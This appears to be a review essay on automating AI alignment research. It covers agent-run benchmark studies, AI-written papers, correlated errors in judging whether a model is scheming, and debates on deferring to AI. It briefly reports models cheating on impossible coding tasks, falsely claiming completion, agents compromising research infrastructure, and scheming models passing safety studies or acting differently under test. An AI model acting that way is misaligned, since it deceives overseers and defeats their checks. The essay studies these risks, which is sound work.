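People's choice of benchmarks mattered. When agents had only one benchmark to improve for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads), their best method closed 70.9% of the distance on it. On two others, the method closed 2% and made the model worse (−11.9%), respectively. Agents never chose the benchmarks, so the study can't show whether they would have chosen worse ones than people did.

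A later version of the paper makes more modest claims. Its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to problems that researchers already know how to measure. The abstract now calls the human proposals "one-shot" and says the methods "largely" preserve general ability. The original said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The new wording refers to benchmarks specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans selected them. The main results are the same, and the abstract still suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

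### When agents build the test

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the more open-ended job of creating a benchmark for other research agents. In the paper's system, AutoBenchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 builds ten tasks and revises them over ten rounds. Other agents attempt the tasks after each round. The aim is a benchmark hard enough that they score low, because one that every agent passes can't measure progress.

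An agent could lower the test-takers' scores by making the tasks impossible, so five AI judges also check each version for faults. They caught one version that left the answers in files the test-takers could read, much as the MATS fellow's Claude had put the answer in a file name. The system keeps the hardest version that passes every check.

Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave at the start. The agent got nothing beyond general rules, a one-sentence brief, or a detailed specification with a selection of source material. Rebuttal Bench asks whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, and Graveyard Bench asks for research ideas that aren't known dead ends. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, then attempted the final versions:

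| Benchmark | No direction | One sentence | Detailed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | 98.0 | – | – |
| Rebuttal Bench | – | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | – | 90.7 | 84.4 |

The 98.0 comes from a single run in which the agent also picked the subject. The drop to 83.1 could therefore mean that judging rebuttals is harder than whatever the agent chose, not that the sentence helped. Comparing 83.1 with 65.9 is better because the subject stays the same. Each benchmark has only ten tasks, though, so the 17-point difference is less than full credit on two tasks. Other models showed a bigger difference. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron, which also had no influence on the revisions, scored 81 on the one-sentence version of Rebuttal Bench and 39.1 on the detailed one.

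It's also unclear which part of the detailed direction helped, because the specification always came with the selected sources. A well-chosen folder of real peer reviews might account for most of the improvement.

A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, avoids this problem. It asks agents to fix bugs that make training worse without causing an error. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two and gave one branch three instructions: set jobs that take several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade fixes by how the code behaves. In that branch, Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 and Nemotron's to 48.8. In the other, they fell only to 88.1 and 83.8. Both branches used the same agent, subject and sources, so this is the paper's cleanest evidence that human direction helped, although it comes from one split.

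Harder benchmarks aren't necessarily better. The five judges all ran on Muse Spark, the same model that built the benchmarks, so they could share its blind spots. Li and colleagues also favour research in which people and AI work together, and their results support that view.

### When researchers hand over their own questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished submissions to the NeurIPS conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and money for GPUs to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

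One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. The researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents rejected them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model would work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

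AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, even though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The agents weren't dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

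A rerun of the data-detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software had most of the same failures, although that agent used its whole budget in about two days. This makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers. The team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But the reviews describe such basic faults that bias probably didn't change the verdict. The agents had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result.

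### Does it depend on who supplies the metric?

A natural explanation for these results is that human direction adds little when people have already supplied a metric, and more when someone still has to invent one. An agent can use a fast, reliable score to find out which ideas work, but without one it needs someone to tell it what a good result would look like.

| Study | What guided the agents | Amount of trial and error | Effect of human direction |
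|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | One score | 800 agent-hours | Varied starting points helped, a fixed workflow hurt |
| Chen and colleagues, August | Three to five benchmarks | About 150 scored methods per behaviour | Human ideas made no clear difference |
| Li and colleagues | Test-takers' scores and AI judges | Ten rounds | Detailed direction helped, one sentence had mixed effects |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Conference standards and AI reviews | One paper in six days | Not tested |

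The August result fits this explanation well, but the rejected papers fit it only partly. The agents in that experiment failed without a metric, but none of them worked under a researcher's direction, so nobody knows whether direction would have prevented the rejections. It probably would have helped. A supervisor could have looked at the tiny datasets on the first day and told the agent not to give up yet, the kind of advice the MATS mentors gave every Thursday.

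The April study fits less well, because starting directions mattered there even though the metric was clear. But those directions were too vague to show the agents what would work. They kept the nine agents from all trying the same thing, and a program could perhaps do that equally well by assigning topics at random.

AutoBenchmark fits this explanation least well. The task had a metric, even though the agent had to decide what to measure and how. The agent was trying to lower a number, and human direction lowered that same number. The most the explanation can claim is that direction helps when the agent can't tell from the score what to try next. For example, a score of 92 on SilentTrain Bench showed that the tasks were too easy, but not that longer jobs and complete source files would make them harder.

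Other differences between the studies could explain the pattern just as well:

- **Number of attempts:** The August agents could recover from a bad start because they had about 150 tries. With only ten rounds, good advice at the beginning is worth much more.
- **Timing of the advice:** The August researchers wrote their ideas without seeing any results. On SilentTrain Bench, people had watched five rounds before they stepped in. Advice from the August researchers might also have helped if they had given it halfway through.
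- **Existing literature:** Researchers have published many methods for reducing sycophancy and jailbreaks, so the August agents already had plenty of human ideas to work from. There is much less to copy when building a new benchmark for research agents.

The studies also used different models and measured success in different ways. None of the four teams ran an experiment that could separate these explanations. Such an experiment would have to give the same agents the same question and the same number of attempts, and vary only whether they have a metric and whether a person directs them.

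For now, the explanation is plausible enough to affect how the researcher in the deception project spends her time. The August study defined deception as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. Agents could greatly reduce deception by that definition and still leave her with a seller who misleads buyers without lying. If she has one free morning before starting the agents, she should probably spend it on the metric and let them find the training method.

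## Which judgments are hardest to hand over to AI?

The researcher in the deception project has one metric to worry about, but a company deciding whether a new model is safe has to weigh many studies, each with its own metric. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assessment could go badly wrong if AI agents do most of the research, even if no agent intends harm. All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

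They consider a plan in which people and one generation of AI agents work on aligning the next generation. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate looks good enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so sabotage plays no part in the argument, which runs as follows:

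1. Nobody can measure directly whether a powerful model is aligned, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what happens. Researchers measure proxies, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply.
2. Many such judgments are "fuzzy", meaning that they have no clear standard of success, and people get them systematically wrong. (Spotting a bus in a photo is fuzzy too, but people do it reliably.)
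3. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss.
4. Even when each study is right about its own uncertainty, the studies can all be wrong together. They share assumptions and methods, the agents share weights and training data, and the reviewers share biases.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. In alignment, the correction might come only after a company has deployed a misaligned model.

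An assessment could then be convincing but wrong. The third premise has the least direct support so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. They concede that people can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily, but they predict that errors will become harder to catch as more capable agents do work that is harder to check.

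### Ten studies and one flaw

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with ten hypothetical papers. Each provides evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose that before any testing, there is a 20% chance the model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming passes every study. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model also passes every study. If the theory is right, each study still misses a scheming model half the time, independently of the others. A single study therefore misses a scheming model 55% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5).

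If the model passes $n$ studies, the chance that it is scheming is

$$P = \frac{0.2\,m}{0.2\,m + 0.8}$$

where $m$ is the chance that a scheming model passes all of them. Someone who treats the studies as independent will use $m = 0.55^n$. The correct value is $m = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^n$.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies were independent | Actual chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
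| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 2.4% |

After ten studies, the risk is nearly 40 times as high as it seems, even though every study reported its own error rate correctly. Another 90 studies of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk. One extra study that doesn't depend on the same theory would reduce it from 2.5% to 1.4%, even if that study also missed scheming 55% of the time.

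In the forum discussion of the paper's summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one reader thought the paper put too much emphasis on overconfidence. The reader argued that people will know some AI research is bad without knowing which, so they will discount all of it, and the main problem would be weak evidence. For example, people might give millions of AI papers the weight of a few thousand human ones.

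That is plausible, but the discount has to apply to the whole body of research. In the example, someone who cautiously assumes that each study misses scheming 80% of the time will estimate the risk at 2.6% after ten studies, which is about right. After 100 studies, the same assumption gives a risk of practically zero.

The right discount is also hard to know in advance. Another reader compared this to the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated how risks were correlated from a period when house prices had only risen, and the estimates failed when prices fell.

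### How often models make the same mistake

The example assumes a shared flaw, but researchers have measured shared errors in simpler tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges pick the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. Together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, by the same formula that gives the effective number of research directions in a field.

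GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this correlation, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled items.

Independent errors help a panel of AI judges only if the judges are also accurate enough. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

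A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a person who didn't know the law couldn't have told which model to believe.

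### Whether people are more independent

People make correlated errors too, as the belief in the aether shows. Forecasting allows a rough comparison between people and AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions with known outcomes to three older models from different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The real gap is probably smaller. If two forecasters both put an event at 50% and it happens, they share an error because of the outcome, not a common bias. The human figures also come from a separate study.

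Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT varied across topics in much the same way as the models' biases. The comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models learned the biases from people. If so, a human reviewer may miss a model's error because she would have made it herself.

AI agents aren't always more uniform than people. In the immigration experiment in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Codex used methods as varied as those of human teams, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses. Human researchers' views on immigration were associated with their estimates, but telling the agents to hold anti-immigration views didn't shift the agents' estimates. But on a scale that combined several questions, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction.

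Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI research to be worse than human research. The most convincing is that rewarding agents in training for work that reviewers accept removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Human researchers want approval too, but they aren't retrained after every review. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to rush.

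Bowkis and colleagues' argument about "alien" mistakes, which people wouldn't make and so might not look for, is less convincing. Their example is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. But the MATS fellow caught Claude making almost the same mistake. A reviewer whose weaknesses differ from the agent's may also be a better check than one who shares them. Bowkis and colleagues add that future agents might use arguments no human can follow. That would be a serious problem, but current assistants don't pose it.

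### Automating the checkable work first

Carlsmith is more optimistic because he thinks people can check a lot of alignment research. He groups research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only need to see whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of telling good work from bad. Their record is much weaker in conceptual research such as philosophy, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

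This grouping doesn't depend on how hard the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because people could test its predictions.

Evidence from an output and evidence from the process behind it also affect each other. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a good story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. For the same reason, a well-argued paper is weaker evidence if the AI that wrote it was rewarded in training for persuading reviewers.

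Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using the extra labour to develop ways of checking conceptual work. He suggests several experiments:

- Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help.
- They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI debate helps people find mistakes they had missed.
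- They could train a model on problems of difficulty level 1 and test it on level 2. This would give some evidence about level 3, where nobody can check the answers.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, including ones where an expert knows the answer and a non-expert has to find it with AI help. They are less confident that the results would carry over to the tasks that matter. If debate exposes 90% of planted mistakes, that only shows it works on mistakes somebody knew how to plant, and a safety assessment may contain mistakes that no expert would recognise. Likewise, good performance at level 2 is evidence about level 3 only if the step up is similar, and nobody can check that directly.

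They also question how much of the early work can be checked. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the tests and how to interpret the transcripts. Carlsmith accepts that people have to interpret experiments, but points out that they can often test the predictions that follow from an interpretation. This is a good answer when the question is why a trained seller became vague, but it helps less when the question is whether a small simulated seller resembles a much more capable model that nobody has built yet.

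One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected, much as Chan and colleagues do, that progress is easier to measure in capabilities than in alignment. Carlsmith replied that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

Carlsmith's proposal to do checkable research first still makes sense, because that research is useful in itself and some of the checking methods may work. But it doesn't remove the need for human judgment at the end. He thinks even the case for trusting the first AI systems to do expert-level alignment research would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual advances.

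### When a person directs the work

At the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people still make most of the important judgments, including whether results apply outside the experiment, whether a metric still measures the right thing and whether there is enough evidence. The same problem is therefore weaker when AI assists under human direction. A researcher who designed the studies is more likely to know what they have in common, and she can choose a different method for the next one.

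In the example with ten studies, cutting the chance that the shared theory is wrong from 10% to 5% would lower the risk of scheming from 2.5% to 1.3%. Careful human direction could have a similar effect by catching half of the shared flaws before anyone relied on the results. More studies based on the same theory could not reduce the risk as much, however many there were.

But teams can also share a flaw because they use the same tools. Suppose ten careful researchers each lead a team studying deceptive sellers, and all ten teams use the same language model to estimate what the buyer believes. If that model underestimates how much vague answers mislead people, all ten teams could wrongly report that their sellers have become less deceptive. Hiring additional careful researchers wouldn't fix this unless one of them asked real buyers what they believed.

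Software could help by tracking which assumptions and datasets studies share. One participant in the forum discussion has been building an interface that shows this for AI-run projects. If three projects use the same faulty dataset, a researcher could see at once that all three results are in doubt. The participant hasn't yet found a version good enough to replace their usual way of working, and such a tool can only list assumptions that someone has noticed.

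### Grounds for four judgments

A person can have some independent grounds for each of the main judgments in alignment research, but those grounds get weaker as the judgments get broader.

| Judgment | Grounds that don't depend on the AI's verdict | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to study | Failures that people have seen in real models; objections from researchers with other approaches | Whether everyone has overlooked a more important question |
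| Which metric to use | Cases with known answers; ratings from people who haven't seen the metric's scores | Whether the metric still works on a more capable model |
| How much weight to give the evidence | A list of what the studies share; a new study that doesn't share it; a record of predicting experimental results correctly | Shared assumptions that nobody has noticed |
| Whether a system is safe | All of the above; outside reviewers who run their own tests; experience with limited use | How the system will behave where nobody can safely test it |

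Choosing research questions is the safest of these judgments to share with AI. A bad choice usually wastes time, and other teams can hedge against it by studying something else. But Bowkis and colleagues count steering a whole body of research as hard to supervise, because a gap in what everyone studies may not show up in any result.

A bad metric does more damage than a mistake in weighing the evidence, because it affects every study that uses it. But people can test a metric before relying on it, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their 20 raters. It is harder to test how well someone weighs evidence. A researcher can learn how well she predicts the results of individual experiments, but she will rarely find out whether she drew the right conclusion from a hundred of them together.

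Deciding that a system is safe is the hardest judgment to hand over. Mistakes in the other three judgments carry over into it, and a wrong answer may do harm before anyone can correct it. An AI's confident verdict adds little if it comes from the same kind of model that did the studies.

People can still hand over parts of this decision. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes partial deference, in which people rely on AI for some tasks or subjects and do the work themselves in others. A specialist in testing physical AI systems, who also joined the forum discussion, suggested one part that people can supervise. Engineers can measure whether tests have covered the relevant situations and whether the system behaved acceptably in each, and they can keep looking for kinds of situations they have missed. The specialist conceded that this can't show whether a proxy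 is relevant to alignment or how to combine correlated evidence. The specialist also thought the problem would remain hardest where a system behaves differently because someone is testing it.

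## Is human-directed assistance a lasting arrangement or a step towards automation?

A team that lets an agent make coding decisions this year may let it choose the baselines next year and the research questions the year after. Supporters of AI assistants disagree about whether this should happen. Jan Leike and Carlsmith see assistance as a step towards AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Two researchers at Meta want people to remain partners in AI research permanently. Others would keep the assistants but slow AI development to give people time to do the research. John Wentworth doubted that weak AI tools would help much with the hardest problems.

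### The alignment MVP

Leike argued in 2022 that the alignment field had more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them, and that an alignment MVP (minimal viable product), the simplest AI good enough to do this research, would let organisations turn computing power into alignment progress. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. It wouldn't have to be fully aligned either, and it could do useful research without access to the open internet. Its main job would be to help align a more capable system, which could then help align the next one.

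Leike assumed that judging an idea is often easier than having it, and asked what the best of a million AI-generated alignment ideas would look like. Finding that idea would take a very accurate judge. Suppose 100 of the million are good, and a reviewer recognises all of them but also approves 1% of the bad ones. She approves about 10,100 ideas, 99% of them bad. Leike answered doubts about evaluation by saying that people who can't recognise a good proposal can't adopt one from a human colleague either.

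Carlsmith's main argument is that if AI greatly speeds up capabilities research while alignment still depends on a few slow humans, those humans will probably run out of time unless the problem turns out to be easy. He also argues that aiming for an alignment MVP, an aligned AI researcher at the level of human experts, rules out very little. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Anyone who could work out how to build the superintelligence could therefore build the MVP instead and have it do the rest of the work faster.

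An alignment MVP can still work under supervision. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which AI research proceeds automatically and people evaluate it as it appears, stepping in only when they find a problem. People are still involved, but the arrangement depends on their ability to notice problems in work they didn't direct.

Some people think AI that does alignment research itself will come too late to plan around. One participant in the forum discussion *Alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning* distinguished it from AI that only assists researchers by asking what happens when the number of processors doubles. Progress nearly doubles if AI does the research, but human time still limits progress if AI only assists. The participant expected AI that does the research to arrive very close to the most dangerous stage of AI development.

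A reply to Leike in *A minimal viable product for alignment* took a position in between. Its author thought getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing alignment research directly. The two also overlap, because working a lot on alignment is a good way to learn how to automate it.

Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and still holds much the same view. According to Transformer, he thinks aligning AI smarter than people is much harder than building a model that researchers trust more than themselves to do alignment research. He conceded in January 2026 that the field is still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that a chatbot's good behaviour is very little evidence of how a more capable model will behave when it works independently.

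### Acceleration and deference

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer has written about when people could safely "pass the buck" to AI agents. He expected the agents' trustworthiness to be the hardest thing to verify. One argument for passing the buck would be that more human-supervised research on the decision would add little.

His follow-up, *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, responds to an objection from Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky that he sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgments of alignment research may learn their mistakes.

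One commenter replied that speeding up alignment research is a different goal from building AI that people are happy to defer to. A calculator speeds up research, but nobody has to trust it to run a project. Redwood Research defines deference as letting AI do virtually all the work of developing its successors, manage other risks and make strategic decisions. An AI trusted this way needs to be free of hidden goals and have good judgment where feedback is poor or missing.

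Suppose an agent misinterprets one experiment in ten, and a researcher's checks catch 80% of these mistakes. Two wrong conclusions per 100 experiments get through. If she defers to the agent instead of checking, ten get through. The agent would have to make a fifth as many mistakes to bring that back down to two, and she would no longer find out how many it makes.

The commenter guessed that safety work could go five to ten times faster with cheap, fast AI that could do week-long machine-learning tasks but had no interesting ideas of its own. A critic of Clymer's proposal objected that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work. Researchers often need to know the details of an experiment to learn from it, and finding them out takes time. The critic also thought that solving alignment requires a person to understand intelligence and agency deeply, and that a long series of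 such tasks probably wouldn't produce that understanding.

They disagreed even more about how much this research would achieve, and neither had measurements to settle the matter. The commenter guessed that huge amounts of ordinary experimental work, done very well, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The critic thought this couldn't be right because the methods would tend to fail together, much like the ten studies in the example from Bowkis and colleagues.

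The critic also recalled a 2023 conversation in which Clymer said that AI good at writing code but dumb in other ways would greatly speed up interpretability experiments. The critic had expected that only a full agent able to learn would help much, and that such an agent would bring its own alignment problems. Each was partly right. Coding agents have made many experiments much quicker to run, but according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had to temporarily shut down part of its training system in July after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

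### A partnership meant to last

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers build AI specifically to do research with people. They call this "co-improvement" because people and AI would each make the other better at research. They reject the alternative, in which AI improves itself and people leave the process as soon as possible.

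Weston and Foerster claim that co-improvement would be faster as well as safer, because AI can't yet improve itself fully and people and AI are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs in AI took a lot of effort and came after many dead ends, so better help with research should bring the next one sooner. Coding ability improved greatly once companies trained for it, and they expect the same of collaboration. They want benchmarks and training data for skills such as choosing problems together, designing experiments and analysing errors. Such a benchmark could give an agent credit for helping the researcher in the deception project notice that her metric rewards vagueness.

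The argument for speed weakens as AI improves. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and they expect successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. They also want people to remain "always a necessary" part of decisions, but don't explain what would keep them necessary once AI is better at every part of the work. Their case is stronger for the period before that, when people can correct the course at each step, but they support it with no experiment. In Anthropic's August study, human ideas made no clear difference on problems that already had a metric.

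The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a similar future that Anthropic considers possible, in which AI makes companies far more efficient while people keep control of the direction. It reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now, and could examine very little of it.

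### Wentworth's objection and the replies

By early 2023, Wentworth was arguing that most people who wanted to build AI tools for alignment research would fail to make anything very valuable. He compared them to the founders of a startup that sells tools to laboratory biologists but has nobody with laboratory experience. He guessed that this lack of experience would cut the chance of a really useful product about tenfold. He thought people often turned to building tools to avoid working on the hard problems.

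In his own research, coding an experiment took hours to days, but working out which experiment would be useful took weeks to months. If the design takes 15 working days and the code takes two, an assistant that codes instantly speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.13. A theorem prover could show him that a definition wouldn't let him prove what he wanted, but not how close he was. He would have started with tools for writing down what good researchers keep track of in their heads, such as the example they picture while working through some mathematics.

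One person building such tools mostly agreed, and had already spent six months developing expertise in alignment for this reason. They planned to keep alternating between research and building tools, so that each tool would address a problem they had encountered themselves.

Another reader thought a lack of experience would lower the chance of success by 30% to 80%, not 90%, because researchers in many fields benefit from general products like Google Scholar. But this reader doubted that a single product often triples anyone's output, and suggested testing this by asking whether you would rather work nine hours a day without the tool or three hours with it. A third pointed out that alignment researchers had derived some mathematics from scratch and only later learned that much of it already existed under another name. A tool that found it earlier would have helped with theory, even if it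 generated no new ideas.

Today's coding agents are far stronger than the tools Wentworth was criticising, and language models have since helped prove a theorem that he and David Lorell had been working on. His objection is too pessimistic if it means that AI can't help with theory. His point about choosing what to work on has held up better, because people had already found the definitions used in that theorem.

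### Slowing down instead of handing over

Few people who call for slower AI development want a slowdown to replace automated alignment research entirely. The critic of Clymer's proposal comes closest. They think people could learn to build a limited AI that they understand well, and were baffled that most of the field had given up trying. They thought that having early general AI systems run large numbers of experiments would be chaotic, and that there were better futures to aim for.

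Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks that if people could hold back AI capabilities for a long time, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the labour they trust most, which for a while would be human. But he doubts they can, and thinks it's unwise to count on a long global pause. So he wants restraint mainly to create time for automated alignment research.

Anthropic's position is similar. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated slowdowns to give safety measures more time. The company has also asked for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development in a way others can verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Meanwhile, it is giving more of its own research to Claude, so it is asking for time to make automation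 safer rather than for an alternative to automation.

A partial restriction can easily leave the overall pace unchanged, as OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows. New security rules limited where researchers could run its Astra model, and computing power for Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total across the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. A slowdown meant to help alignment researchers would have to cover all of a company's models, or move the freed computing power to alignment.

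### What the companies report about automation

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says this system would work under human supervision, and according to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human involvement. If both descriptions are right, people could be supervising research whose questions they didn't choose.

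The companies' figures for current work are all self-reported:

| Company | What it measured in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent work for each eight-hour day of human work, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour days |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person intervened, over six months | More than half |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
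| Anthropic | Work in which AI at least does large parts under close direction, August | More than 90% |
| Anthropic | Work that AI does fully autonomously, August | None |

OpenAI's intervention figure comes from an AI classifier and covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. The figure shows that agents still need people, but not what they need them for. An intervention might correct a serious error in the experiment or just answer a question about file formats. A lack of intervention is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have done well or the researcher may not have checked its work.

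OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, and that people still set research priorities. The small amount of planning text is weak evidence that people set the priorities, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

Anthropic based its 26% on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint. This is probably better evidence than the survey of 16 staff behind its February assessment, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes. Outsiders still can't check the rating. The figures from both companies cover AI research in general, so they don't show how much alignment research is led by AI.

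### What pushes people out of the research

Competition is the most obvious pressure towards automation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". When human judgment is the slowest step, a company that keeps it for every decision risks falling behind one that doesn't. The software company that He and colleagues studied kept up with its growing output by reviewing less.

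Better models also make checking feel less worthwhile. If an agent gets one result in five wrong, a reviewer finds an error every five checks on average. If it gets one in 200 wrong, she may read for weeks without finding one, and will be tempted to approve the next result unread.

The amount of work makes routine approval even more likely. At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Giving each agent five minutes of human attention a day would take more than 300 people working full-time. Anthropic instead relies on an automatic monitoring system, which flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach people. This monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, not mistaken research, but checking research by hand would be at least as hard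 at this scale.

### Would companies spend AI labour on alignment?

Both Leike's plan and Carlsmith's depend on companies actually using their AI researchers for alignment. Michael Dickens, who writes on the EA Forum, doubts that they will. AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small share of them to alignment, and he expects the companies to divide AI labour in the same way. He predicts that the leading company will have a rival at most a few months behind, and so will claim that it still can't risk switching to alignment work.

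The companies could reply that today's models are far from dangerous, and that they will change their priorities when the danger is near. Dickens answers that a company with this intention should prove it by putting safety first now.

One commenter thought that keeping alignment's share of labour unchanged might be enough. If a company spends 5% of its labour on alignment and AI makes all its labour ten times as productive, alignment and capabilities work both grow tenfold, so the balance between them stays the same. This is enough only if 5% was enough before and the difficulty of alignment doesn't grow faster than its researchers' productivity. The commenter still thought that pausing capabilities work for even a few years, once AI reached roughly human level, would help massively, but thought this unlikely to happen.

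Anthropic reported that during one week in July 2026, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. For the part of the research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Safety's larger share of the AI-driven work is mildly encouraging, but about 88% of that work still went to other things, and one week can't show a trend.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research often needs less of it. Anthropic itself gave this caution, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Regular figures for the share of agents' working time spent on alignment research would answer Dickens's question more directly.

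### What could keep people in charge

Refusing ever to hand alignment research over to AI also relies on uncertain assumptions. One participant in another forum discussion argued that it can work only if today's approaches to alignment keep working however capable AI becomes, or if people keep up well enough to help develop new ones whenever the old ones fail. Another participant replied that alignment may not need new methods forever. Engineers steer each new rocket using the same laws of motion, and alignment might eventually rely on equally general principles. If so, people would have to direct the research only until they found those principles, but nobody knows whether such principles exist.

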